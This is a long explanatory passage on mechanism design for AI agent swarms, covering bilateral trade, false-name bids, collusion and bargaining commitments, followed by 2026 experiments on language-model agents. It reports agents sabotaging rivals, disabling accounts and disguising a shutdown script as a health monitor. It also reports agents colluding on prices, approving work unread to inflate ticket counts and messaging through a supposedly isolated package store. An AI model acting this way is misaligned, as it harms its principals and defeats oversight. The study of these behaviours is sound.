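Payments solve the voting problem but have their own limit. Suppose agent S has reserved tonight's slot on the test machine and agent B wants to buy it. Each agent knows what the slot is worth to itself, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100.

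Ideally, B would get the slot whenever B values it more, neither agent would expect to lose by taking part, and nobody else would have to add money. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no mechanism can achieve all three while also giving both agents a reason to report their values honestly. The result holds even if honesty only has to be each agent's best strategy on average, assuming the other agent is honest.

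VCG fails because it needs a subsidy. If the slot is worth $40 to S and $60 to B, then B pays $40, S receives $60, and the arbiter has to find the missing $20. The shortfall always equals the whole gain from the trade. With $100 as the unit, and *s* and *b* as the two agents' values, the average gain is

∫₀¹ ∫₀ᵇ (*b* − *s*) d*s* d*b* = 1/6.

The average subsidy is therefore also 1/6, or $16.67 for each pair of agents that meets. No other efficient mechanism needs a smaller subsidy. B can always understate how much it wants the slot, so the mechanism must leave B enough profit to make honesty worthwhile, and it must do the same for S. These profits average at least 1/6 for each agent, or 1/3 together, but the trades create only 1/6.

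Without a subsidy, the best rule transfers the slot from S to B only if B values it at least $25 more than S does. The average gain is $14.06, which is 84% of the maximum. The rule blocks 44% of worthwhile trades, each of which would have gained less than $25.

Ordinary haggling can do equally well. Suppose seller S and buyer B name prices at the same moment and trade at the average if B's price is at least as high as S's. In one equilibrium, S asks for $51.67 when the slot is worth $40 to it, and B offers $48.33 when the slot is worth $60 to it. They don't trade, although a trade would have created $20 of value. Yet no other bargaining rules would do better on average without a subsidy.

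An arbiter can also post a fixed price of $50 and let both agents accept or refuse. This is strategyproof and produces an average gain of $12.50, three-quarters of the maximum. But an arbiter that keeps the difference between what B pays and what S receives would maximise its profit by allowing only trades that create a gain of at least $50, which would cut the average gain to $8.33.

The theorem assumes that agents value money and the slot separately and are indifferent to risk. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade becomes possible if agents are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth has a strong enough effect on what they will pay. This may help people more than software agents, because a coding agent that gets one point for every unspent dollar fits the theorem's assumptions exactly.

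| Premise | Way out | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No outside money | Somebody pays a subsidy | $16.67 per pair on average |
| Both agents take part willingly | A principal orders them to take part | Some agents expect to lose |
| Every worthwhile trade happens | Require a gap of $25 | 16% of the gain |
| Values can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges | Set a price between the few possible values | Any small chance of a value in between restores the problem |
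| There is one buyer and one seller | Bring many of each into one market | The slots must be interchangeable |

In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) applies the theorem to negotiations over improving old buildings. He argues that the useful question is which property to relax and how much is lost by relaxing it. For a swarm that trades test slots, losing 16% of the gain may well be acceptable.

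### One agent with two names

VCG is strategyproof only if each agent reports under a single name. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) examines what happens when one bidder can pose as several.

Suppose two machines are available, and A and B each need both and have no use for just one. The pair is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. If both bid honestly in a VCG auction, A wins and pays 8. But B can pose as two agents, B1 and B2, that each bid 10 for one machine. Their bids total 20 and beat A's 10. VCG charges B1 for the loss it causes the others. Without B1, the others could get a value of at most 10, and with B1 they still get 10, because B2 wins its machine. B1 therefore pays nothing. The same is true of B2, so B gets both machines free even though A values them more.

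A false name can also serve as a decoy. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 for two items together and another offers 40 for the first item alone. A third wants only the second item, which is worth 20 to it, so it would lose by bidding honestly. Instead it bids 60 for the second item and uses a false name to bid 100 for the first. Both bids win, and the decoy owes 40 while the bidder owes nothing. The bidder collects its item and abandons the decoy without paying the 40.

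No other auction can fully solve this problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that an auction for bundles of goods can't always be efficient if it also makes honest bidding under one name every agent's best strategy. The argument runs as follows:

1. C values machine 1 at 10, D values machine 2 at 10, and A values the pair at 12. An efficient auction gives the machines to C and D.
2. C would still win if it claimed a value just above 2, so the auction can't charge C much more than 2. The same applies to D.
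3. An agent that values each machine at 10 could pose as C and D and pay about 4 in total. To discourage this, the auction can't charge the agent more than about 4 when it bids under one name.
4. An agent that values each machine at only 4 could then claim 10 for each and get the pair for about 4. The pair is worth 8 to that agent and 12 to A, so the result is inefficient.

*VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, an auction of *m* items that is safe from bidders using false names achieves at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value in the worst case. That is two-thirds for two items and a tenth for nineteen.

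Keeping VCG despite the risk may be better, since false names can backfire. If C also bids 9 for a single machine, B1 and B2 must pay 9 each, so B spends 18 on a pair worth 8 to it. For two bidders and two identical items, Gafni and colleagues proved that honest bidding is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item. With three or more bidders, no such threshold works for every distribution of values. VCG is also safe from false names when agents bid for identical machines and each extra machine is worth no more to them than the last.

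A person who invents a second bidder has to open an account for it and keep its story consistent, but an agent can start a copy that does this by itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a "Sybil swarm", in which one party runs many agents with individually valid identities, so checking each agent's credentials doesn't expose the scheme. People can own many agents even when nobody is cheating. Reid and colleagues report that 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 each.

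One remedy, proposed in *Binding Agent ID* (2025), is to tie each agent's identity to its principal, who must be a verified legal person. This makes new identities harder to obtain and leaves someone accountable. A firm with twenty subsidiaries might still be able to register as twenty legal persons.

Conitzer and Yokoo suggest checking only the identities that could have profited together. In the example, the arbiter would ask both B1 and B2 for proof of who owns them. B can provide proof for only one, so the arbiter removes the other. The remaining identity can win at most one machine, which is useless to B. Another remedy is to sell both machines as one lot to the highest bidder, at the price of the second-highest bid. Extra identities can then only raise the price, but the rule wastes a machine whenever the winner needs just one.

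False names also undermine majority voting between two options, because an agent can vote once under each of its names. If names are free, the best rule that gives agents nothing to gain from false votes is for the arbiter to adopt an option only when every vote is for it, and otherwise toss a coin. One dissenter among 101 voters would then reduce the majority's chance of winning to 50%. If each name costs something, the arbiter can do better by giving the leading option a 50% chance of winning plus one percentage point for each vote by which it leads. A false vote is then not worth casting if a new name costs more than 1% of what winning is worth to the agent.

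In a factual dispute, ten copies of an agent that repeat one observation provide no more evidence than one copy. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes rules that stop near-identical reports from gaining extra weight. It also notes that identical reports may come from independent observations, while reports that look different may come from the same one. An arbiter therefore needs a record of what each agent examined.

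### Separate agents that collude

Checking identities does not stop two real agents from doing what B1 and B2 did, because strategyproofness protects only against an agent that lies alone. Suppose C and D belong to different firms and each values one machine at 4. Together the machines are worth 8 to them and 10 to A, so A should win. But if C and D both bid 10, each gets a machine and pays nothing.

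This deal is fragile, however. If C bids 10 and D bids its true value of 4, both still win, but C pays 6 for a machine it values at 4, while D pays nothing. C therefore has to trust D, and an arbiter can try to undermine that trust.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) looks to human institutions for ways to counter collusion among agents. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first member of a cartel that confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by reporting a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined the other members €2.93 billion. A platform for agents could give immunity to the first one that hands over the logs of a secret deal. Sealed bids also help, because colluding agents can't immediately see whether a partner has kept its promise. A platform can also run random audits,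 regularly change which agents meet, and restrict or exclude the agents it catches.

Punishments and rewards work only if they follow the agent. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can slightly modify a sanctioned agent and release it under a new name. The remedies for collusion therefore also depend on solving the problem of false identities.

Agents may also collude without any agreement that one of them could confess to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and could not communicate with each other, but each could learn from the others' responses that cutting prices was unprofitable. The station owners had little reason to stop this because they profited at drivers' expense. Reid and colleagues conclude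 that the rules of a shared market must require controls on collusion, since no firm has a good reason to adopt them alone.

In a swarm, the harder problem is telling collusion from teamwork, because a principal wants its agents to share plans and divide tasks, and two copies of one model may bid alike just because they reason alike. Restricting messages would make secret deals harder, but it would also remove the negotiation that kept the dining philosophers from deadlocking.

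### Demands made before bargaining begins

Private information explains why S and B can miss a good trade, but agents can also fail to agree when each knows exactly what the other wants. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides a negotiation into two phases. The agents first decide whether to make verifiable commitments, such as never accepting less than half, and then bargain within them. If one has committed to accepting no less than 50% and the other no less than 70%, no division satisfies both, and each must take its fallback.

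Suppose A and B are dividing 10 hours on a machine, and each may commit beforehand to accepting at least 6. The table gives A's hours first, then B's.

| | B stays flexible | B commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **A commits to 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

Committing is the best response to a flexible opponent, so both agents have a reason to commit. If they choose at the same time and neither can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 1/5. They clash in 4% of cases and get 4.8 hours each on average, less than if both stayed flexible. With a demand of 7 hours instead of 6, they clash in 16% of cases and average 4.2 hours each.

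The real rate of breakdown could be higher, because agents may not reach an equilibrium, and DiGiovanni does not assume that they will. They may misjudge each other, or commit before thinking it through. An agent may also refuse to learn what the other has committed to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If both do this, neither can adjust its demand to avoid a clash.

An arbiter that controls the machine can ignore such commitments and award each agent 5 hours. An agent that has committed to refusing the award then hurts mainly itself. This doesn't work for a mediator, or for an arbiter with no power over one of the firms.

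Nash's solution can also reward threats. Suppose A commits to deleting a shared cache if there is no deal, which would leave A worse off by 1 and B by 4. The rule now maximises (*x* + 1)(14 − *x*), where *x* is A's share, so A gets 6.5 hours instead of 5. The arbiter can avoid this by basing the fallback on how things stood before the threat, and preferably by denying A permission to delete the cache. Reid and colleagues recommend technical devices that let agents make binding promises. These would help honest traders, but an agent could also use them to make a threat believable.

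Making a breakdown less wasteful can leave both agents worse off. If clashing agents got 2 hours each instead of none, they would lose less by being stubborn. Each would commit with probability 1/3, they would clash in 11% of cases, and their average would fall from 4.8 hours to 4.67. DiGiovanni favours "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how a conflict plays out that leave no agent worse off than before. Here, the agents would have to choose their demands as if a clash would still leave the machine idle, and share the machine only after they had clashed. It is not easy to design agents that can be relied on to do this.

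### When the agents agree and the principal loses

Suppose two coding agents each aim to close as many bug tickets as possible, and each must approve the other's work. Each closes 6 tickets a day if they review carefully and 15 if they approve everything unread, but in the second case many of the bugs remain. Approving everything unread still serves both agents' objectives better. An arbiter that applied Nash's solution to their scores would choose it too, because it gives the higher product of scores (15 × 15 = 225, compared with 6 × 6 = 36).

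Both agents have reported their aims honestly and followed the mechanism's rules, but neither aims to produce a working program. The mechanism is designed to satisfy the aims that agents report. Honest reports and an efficient outcome therefore harm the project, because they help the agents pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

Conflict among agents is therefore separate from conflict between agents and their principals. The payments agent and the search agent may each serve its own team faithfully and still disagree about who should get the last test run. The theorems about voting and trade apply to them, as do the problems of false names and threats, because they want different outcomes. If all agents ranked the outcomes identically, none would have a reason to misreport or threaten, but a well-coordinated swarm may still pursue a harmful end. The ticket agents rank outcomes almost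 identically, and their agreement harms the project. Collusion combines both problems, since rivals gain together by harming someone outside the deal.

Some disagreement can protect the principal. If the reviewing agent were scored on the faults it found, the two agents would argue more, and the program would probably have fewer bugs.

A principal can also forbid certain outcomes no matter what the agents agree on. Ghoroghi proposes this for buildings. A continuously updated simulation of the building would check the agents' joint decisions before they reached the heating or other equipment, and a command that broke a rule would not run. Similarly, software could keep a ticket open until the program passed a test that the agents couldn't edit. Unlike a fine, a block works even on agents that don't care about paying. But it covers only harms that somebody has thought of and can measure, and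 Ghoroghi acknowledges that the simulation may be wrong.

### When one principal owns the whole swarm

Many swarms, such as Carlini's compiler agents and Amazon's warehouse robots, have a single owner. That owner doesn't have to bargain with its agents or pay them to be honest, because it can change their goals.

Having one owner for both S and B removes much of the difficulty. The owner can order them to trade, and any subsidy only moves money between its own accounts. It knows how many agents it has started, so it can easily spot false names. It can also cancel an agent's commitments or stop the agent. If both agents care only about the owner's total gain, S has no reason to overstate what its slot is worth.

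But the owner still has to find the right objective. It could tell 200 agents to care only about the whole project's success, but it would learn little from the result about how well any one of them had worked. Owners use local scores such as closed tickets because they are easier to measure. Counting only tickets that stay closed for a month would discourage careless approval. It would also delay feedback by a month, and agents might avoid difficult bugs, as Cursor's agents avoided hard tasks.

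An agent may also interpret its instructions differently from how the owner meant them, which Reid and colleagues call the specification-execution gap. In their example, an organisation's agents share a daily allowance of calls to an outside service. No agent has a reason to hold back, so the allowance runs out early and every agent's work stalls. The owner can tell the agents to be economical, but an agent with an urgent job may not know whether another agent's job is more urgent. A quota or an internal price would help, so even a single owner may need a mechanism.

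Large firms are also less unified than they look on an organisation chart. If the payments team writes its own agent's instructions, the agent will put the payments team first. A senior manager could change both agents' instructions, but would first have to decide which team's test matters more. The team leaders know most about that, but each has a reason to exaggerate the importance of their own test.

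The owner does not control other principals' agents. Reid and colleagues warn that a system can come to include such agents without anyone planning it, for example when a customer starts using an agent to deal with a firm's automated service. Each principal can then change only its own agent, and may have good reason not to.

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example of two firms choosing agents to negotiate a contract. If both use strong models and neither uses a market-price tool, the firms get payoffs of 3.91 and 4.23. But the first firm always does better with a cheap model, and the second always does better with a cheap model plus the tool, which improves its bargaining position. They therefore end up with 3.90 each, which is less than either would have got if both had used strong models without the tool.

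A platform that banned the tool would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47. The second firm would have a reason to oppose the ban, because its payoff would fall from 3.90 to 3.85. Payments could change the firms' choices instead, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that decentralised systems often have no authority that could impose them.

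## How language-model agents behave in disputes

The theory of bargaining and auctions describes agents that know exactly what they want and choose whatever serves it best. Language-model agents get their aims from a prompt, and their training has taught them to be agreeable and to finish the job. They may bid honestly when lying would get them more, or fight when a compromise would serve them better. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how they behave in disputes.

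### Bids and bargains

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small open models from Meta. In the basic bargaining task, two agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent gets all of the good it prefers, their gains total 400. Splitting both goods evenly produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

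In the first condition, the agents chatted freely. In the second, they followed a structured protocol, taking turns to make formal offers before a deadline. The third used the same protocol, but a program also checked every message. Each model had 30 trials per condition. Efficiency in the table is the share of the maximum gain that the agents achieved when they agreed.

| Model | Method | Agreement | Average efficiency | Standard deviation |
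|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free chat | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol and checker | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free chat | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol and checker | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The protocol helped less with reaching agreement than these figures suggest. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failed chats and found that two had ended in agreements their software had not recognised. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counter-offer. The agents' main weakness was the quality of their deals. Even with the protocol, the smaller model's results in the basic task were little better than an even split. The checker made the results more consistent but hardly changed the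 average.

In the VCG auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, whereas the smaller model did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The inaccurate bids of 75 and 100 did no harm because both exceeded the second-highest bid, 65, which is the price the winner pays. The same bids could do harm if another agent's value were closer to the bidder's own value of 90. If the other agent valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would lose, and the item would go to an agent that values it 10 less. If the other agent valued it at 95, a bid of 100 would win, but the bidder would pay 5 more than the item is worth to it.

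Near-truthful bids therefore give the item to the wrong bidder only when the two values are close, so little value is lost. The smaller model's bids averaged 89 with a standard deviation of 5.4. If they followed a bell curve, a rival that valued the item at 85 and bid honestly would beat the model about 23% of the time. Each of these mistakes would lose 5, the difference between the two values, so the average loss would be just over 1% of the item's value.

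The auction remained strategyproof with both models, since false bids gained nothing, although Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that strategyproofness carried over to only one of them. The smaller model failed to play its dominant strategy of bidding its true value. Its bids fell both above and below the winner's true value of 90, which looks more like imprecision than an attempt to cheat. That value was the same in every trial, so Llama 4 Scout's perfect record covers only a narrow case.

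A message checker can enforce the form of a negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao's checker rejects offers made out of turn, offers that add up to more than the whole, and changes to the deadline. It can also hide bids until the auction closes and stop agents from changing them afterwards, because each agent first submits a code calculated from its bid and the checker later tests whether the bid matches the code. But it cannot detect that an agent bidding 75 values the item at 90, or that a correctly formatted message contains a misleading argument.

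In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and each knew only its own costs. They agreed in one of 24 trials, at 52% efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task's design caused the failures, because all three agents had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds and use a strict message format. They saved no transcripts, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the failures are a reason not to assume that results for two agents apply to three.

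### Mechanisms described in a prompt

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 stories about high-stakes choices, such as whether two rival states should limit autonomous weapons. A language model wrote the stories from a catalogue of AI risks, giving each the structure of one of six classic games from game theory. Two copies of the same model then each advised one side, without communicating with each other. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, averaged over 15 models.

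| Game | Structure | Stories | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, but both are worse off if both defect | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag Hunt | A joint effort pays best, but only if both sides join | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Any matching choice is equally good | 180 | 80% |
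| Battle of the Sexes | Both sides want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No Conflict | One option is best for both sides | 28 | 100% |

The earlier choice between morning and evening slots on a test machine is an example of the Battle of the Sexes game. Identical copies of a model often fail to coordinate in this game because each sticks to its own preferred option. Pairing different models raised success by 6 percentage points on average, but lowered it by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperative model could be paired with a selfish one.

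Cobben and colleagues found large differences between models in stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of stories, compared with 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and gave only the payoffs, the models played the selfish equilibrium about 91% of the time on average. An agent's behaviour in a real dispute may therefore depend on whether its prompt describes the situation, such as a colleague facing a deadline, or only lists scores.

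Cobben and colleagues then tried five mechanisms on six of the models:

- a message in which the other side announces its choice
- a binding contract that commits the other side
- a private recommendation from a trusted mediator
- a contract with penalties for both sides
- a payment for making a particular choice

Each mechanism was written in four styles: conversational, formal, moral, and one that stressed the other party's reliability. The share of socially best outcomes rose from an average of 0.62. The gain ranged from 0.04 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3.2 across models, and from 0.03 for contracts to 0.31 for the mediator across mechanisms.

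However, these mechanisms existed only as extra sentences in the prompt. Nobody paid a penalty or received a payment, and the scores stayed the same. The mediator's text also recommended the action that would lead to a good joint outcome, so the largest gain may mostly reflect how readily models take advice.

In Chicken, contracts raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. Each copy read that the other side had signed a contract to give way, so it often went straight ahead. Real contracts would have prevented these crashes by forcing both sides to give way. The test does not show whether agents would sign such contracts, or keep them after learning that nobody collects the penalties.

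*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) built the mechanisms into the games. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperating agents get 2 each, two defecting agents get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its victim gets 0. If both agents sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 2, a lone defector keeps only 1 and its victim gets 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

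A mediator can have a similar effect without payments. Each agent may let the mediator act for it, and both agents know the mediator's plan in advance. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent. An agent whose partner has delegated gets a payoff of 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by acting alone.

Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, all six models in the study consistently defected. Contracts and mediation were the most effective at producing cooperation among the capable models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful agents became more common, cooperation under the mechanisms increased further. Repeated play of the same game was much less effective when partners changed. This is a problem for large swarms, where the same two agents may seldom meet, and a reason to use transferable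 credits such as karma.

### Collusion and fines

An enforced rule can also restrain agents whose cooperation harms others. *Institutional AI* describes a simulated market with two products and two firms, each firm run by an agent. In each round, the agents decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as total output rises. The agents try to maximise profit and cannot talk to each other, but they can still collude by dividing the market, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition.

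The experiment compared a market without rules, one where the prompt forbade collusion, and one with enforced penalties. GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against one another, with 90 runs for each kind of market. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44.4% with the ban in the prompt, and 5.6% with enforced penalties.

The ban's effect varied between models. On a scale from 0 (no collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), the ban lowered Grok's average score from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each average comes from 15 runs, so the rise may be due to chance, but the ban clearly did not reliably reduce collusion.

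For the enforced rules, a program watched each firm's output and market share. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended the firm. Agents could earn back their standing by competing again. The design follows a simple condition for deterrence:

*p* × *S* ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where *p* is the probability that the program detects and punishes collusion, and *S* is what the punishment costs the firm. If colluding adds $100 and the program catches one case in four, the punishment has to cost at least $400.

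The existence of rules did not by itself stop agents from colluding. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The fines may not explain the whole improvement, because agents in these runs also received a notice about their standing before every round.

The program also looked for the same patterns that the results used to measure collusion, so agents might learn to stay just below its thresholds. Profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, but this doesn't show that agents colluded less, because the fines themselves reduced profits.

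This seems to contradict the finding that prompts alone changed behaviour in GT-HarmBench, but differences between the tests could explain it. Cobben and colleagues' models chose once and never learned that the contracts were empty, while the market agents played many rounds and could see that collusion was profitable. A rule in a prompt may therefore work for a single decision but stop working once an agent has seen what it can gain by ignoring it.

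Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes another test of collusion, in which three to eight agents sold the same product and paid the same wholesale price. When they could send private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list, so blocking private channels would not have stopped the collusion.

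### Three agents migrating one program

Anthropic also studied open conflict in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave each of three copies of the same Claude model its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held the server part of a Python program. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite the program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) but did not tell the agents about one another. Each run lasted up to four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

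Agents whose work disappeared or stopped running soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. With every model, agents began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals'. They wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs, and they disabled the other agents' accounts. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent disguised its shutdown script as a system health monitor.

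Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups: those settled by force, where one agent locked out the others; those settled passively, where all but one agent gave up; those settled by a truce that every agent agreed to; and those never settled. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. When runs with Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models settled, they usually did so within two hours.

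Some Mythos agents locked out their rivals before restoring their access and making peace. In many successful runs, agents apologised in messages attached to the code, removed their malicious programs and asked a person to decide. Asking a person was sensible because the agents could not know which language the principals would choose.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the three versions of the code. The Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win and looked for a test that would seem neutral. The other agents accepted the contest, lost, and gave up their own users' instructions. The contest gave the agents a result they could verify, but nobody had asked the users whether speed was what they cared about. An arbiter should therefore get the criteria from the users before it lets agents compete.

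The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the researchers created the contradictory tasks and gave the agents administrator rights. The experiment can show how such a conflict develops, but the 98% figure does not measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. Removing administrator rights would have prevented many of the lockouts, whether or not the agents were willing to settle.

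Anthropic cautions that its results may not extend to agents in real use, which it expects to behave in more varied ways than the copies in its experiments because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. It also found that more capable agents did not necessarily behave better in a conflict, since the Mythos agents could take forceful action more quickly.

### Sharing a machine without fighting

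*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studies the situation closest to the dispute over the last test run. Each coding agent had a different program to rebuild, its own deadline and its own budget of credits. The agents shared one machine, which they needed both to run the original program and to test their own version.

Before each allocation, the agents stated which place in the queue they wanted, for how long, and how many credits they would pay. They gave reasons and could bargain in private messages. Then each submitted its preferred order, and a scheduler combined these votes. Each agent's remaining budget and deadline were private. Time spent bargaining did not count towards the deadline, but time in the queue did.

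Kumar and colleagues examined eight models and more than 1,500 records of their work. They told the agents to rely mainly on bids, but the agents often made up other rules. An agent might give way now in return for a better place later, or yield to a lower bidder that was close to its deadline. Some kept such promises even when breaking them would have helped, and one reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment."

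These arrangements worked like a karma system without points and relied on agents' memory of earlier tasks. They appeared mainly in newer, more capable models, while older and cheaper ones tended to use simple conventions such as serving the shortest job first. A larger starting budget helped an agent win early on but not later.

The agents' favours also harmed others. Some agents formed coalitions that gave the machine to a partner even when an outsider had an equally good claim. Others gave up a place they were bound to lose anyway and described this as a generous concession. A principal that sees its agents cooperating should therefore also check which agents keep losing.

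Agents without memory and messages can easily exhaust a shared resource. In one Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

### Whom an arbiter can believe

A language model acting as arbiter also has to judge claims from agents that may be wrong or dishonest. Anthropic tested this by having an agent choose routes from the overlapping reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that a scout might lie. At the highest rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

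Believing the majority can be just as harmful. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts held only by individual members showed the other was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An arbiter would do better to collect each side's evidence separately before letting the agents discuss a verdict.

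### Small disputes, larger swarms

The studies test different parts of a dispute, and the most realistic ones offer the least control over what caused the result.

| Study | Agents per dispute | Stakes | Models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albayaydh and Zhao | 2 or 3 | Points | Two small models from 2024 and 2025 | Auction rules and a message checker |
| Cobben and colleagues | 2 | Fictional disasters | Mostly models from 2025 | None |
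| Tewolde and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Points | Six, including Gemini 3 models | Changes to the game |
| *Institutional AI* | 2 | Simulated profit | Three fast models from 2025 | Fines and suspensions |
| Anthropic, rewriting test | 3 | A program on test machines | Claude models from 2026 | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | Several | Machine time for coding tasks | Eight, older and newer | A scheduler that follows votes |

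Newer models made peace more often in Anthropic's tests and kept more promises in tests by Kumar and colleagues. But Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between a model's capability and the social value of its choices, so a designer should repeat such tests after changing models.

In real disputes, agents may first have to discover that they are in conflict. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) presents 155 coding tasks for agents whose principals may not know about one another. Two users might each ask an agent to replace the same sorting function, and each replacement could be correct on its own but incompatible with the other.

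None of these studies tests disputes among hundreds of agents. Anthropic's largest group had 80 agents, which spent 12 hours building a game together. The agents proposed 876 changes when running on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Opus 4.6, but merged few of them in either case. Agents running on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview merged far more, mainly by not editing one another's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a lot of shared code. But the agents in all these groups had a common goal, so their failures were conflicts over shared state, not disputes.

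The best evidence from a larger group comes from the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agents were supposed to be isolated but used a shared store of software packages to post messages to one another. They invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed one another to keep commitments. Large groups of agents can therefore create rules without a designer, but this account, reconstructed after the event, cannot show whether such rules would survive if the agents had different goals.

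The small experiments are not enough to predict how a large swarm would behave. If the 98% truce rate came from three agents that each agreed independently with the same probability, that probability would be 99.3%, and 200 such agents would all agree in only about 26% of runs. But copies of one model tend to act alike, so a large swarm might make peace far more often than this, or all its members might start sabotaging one another at once.
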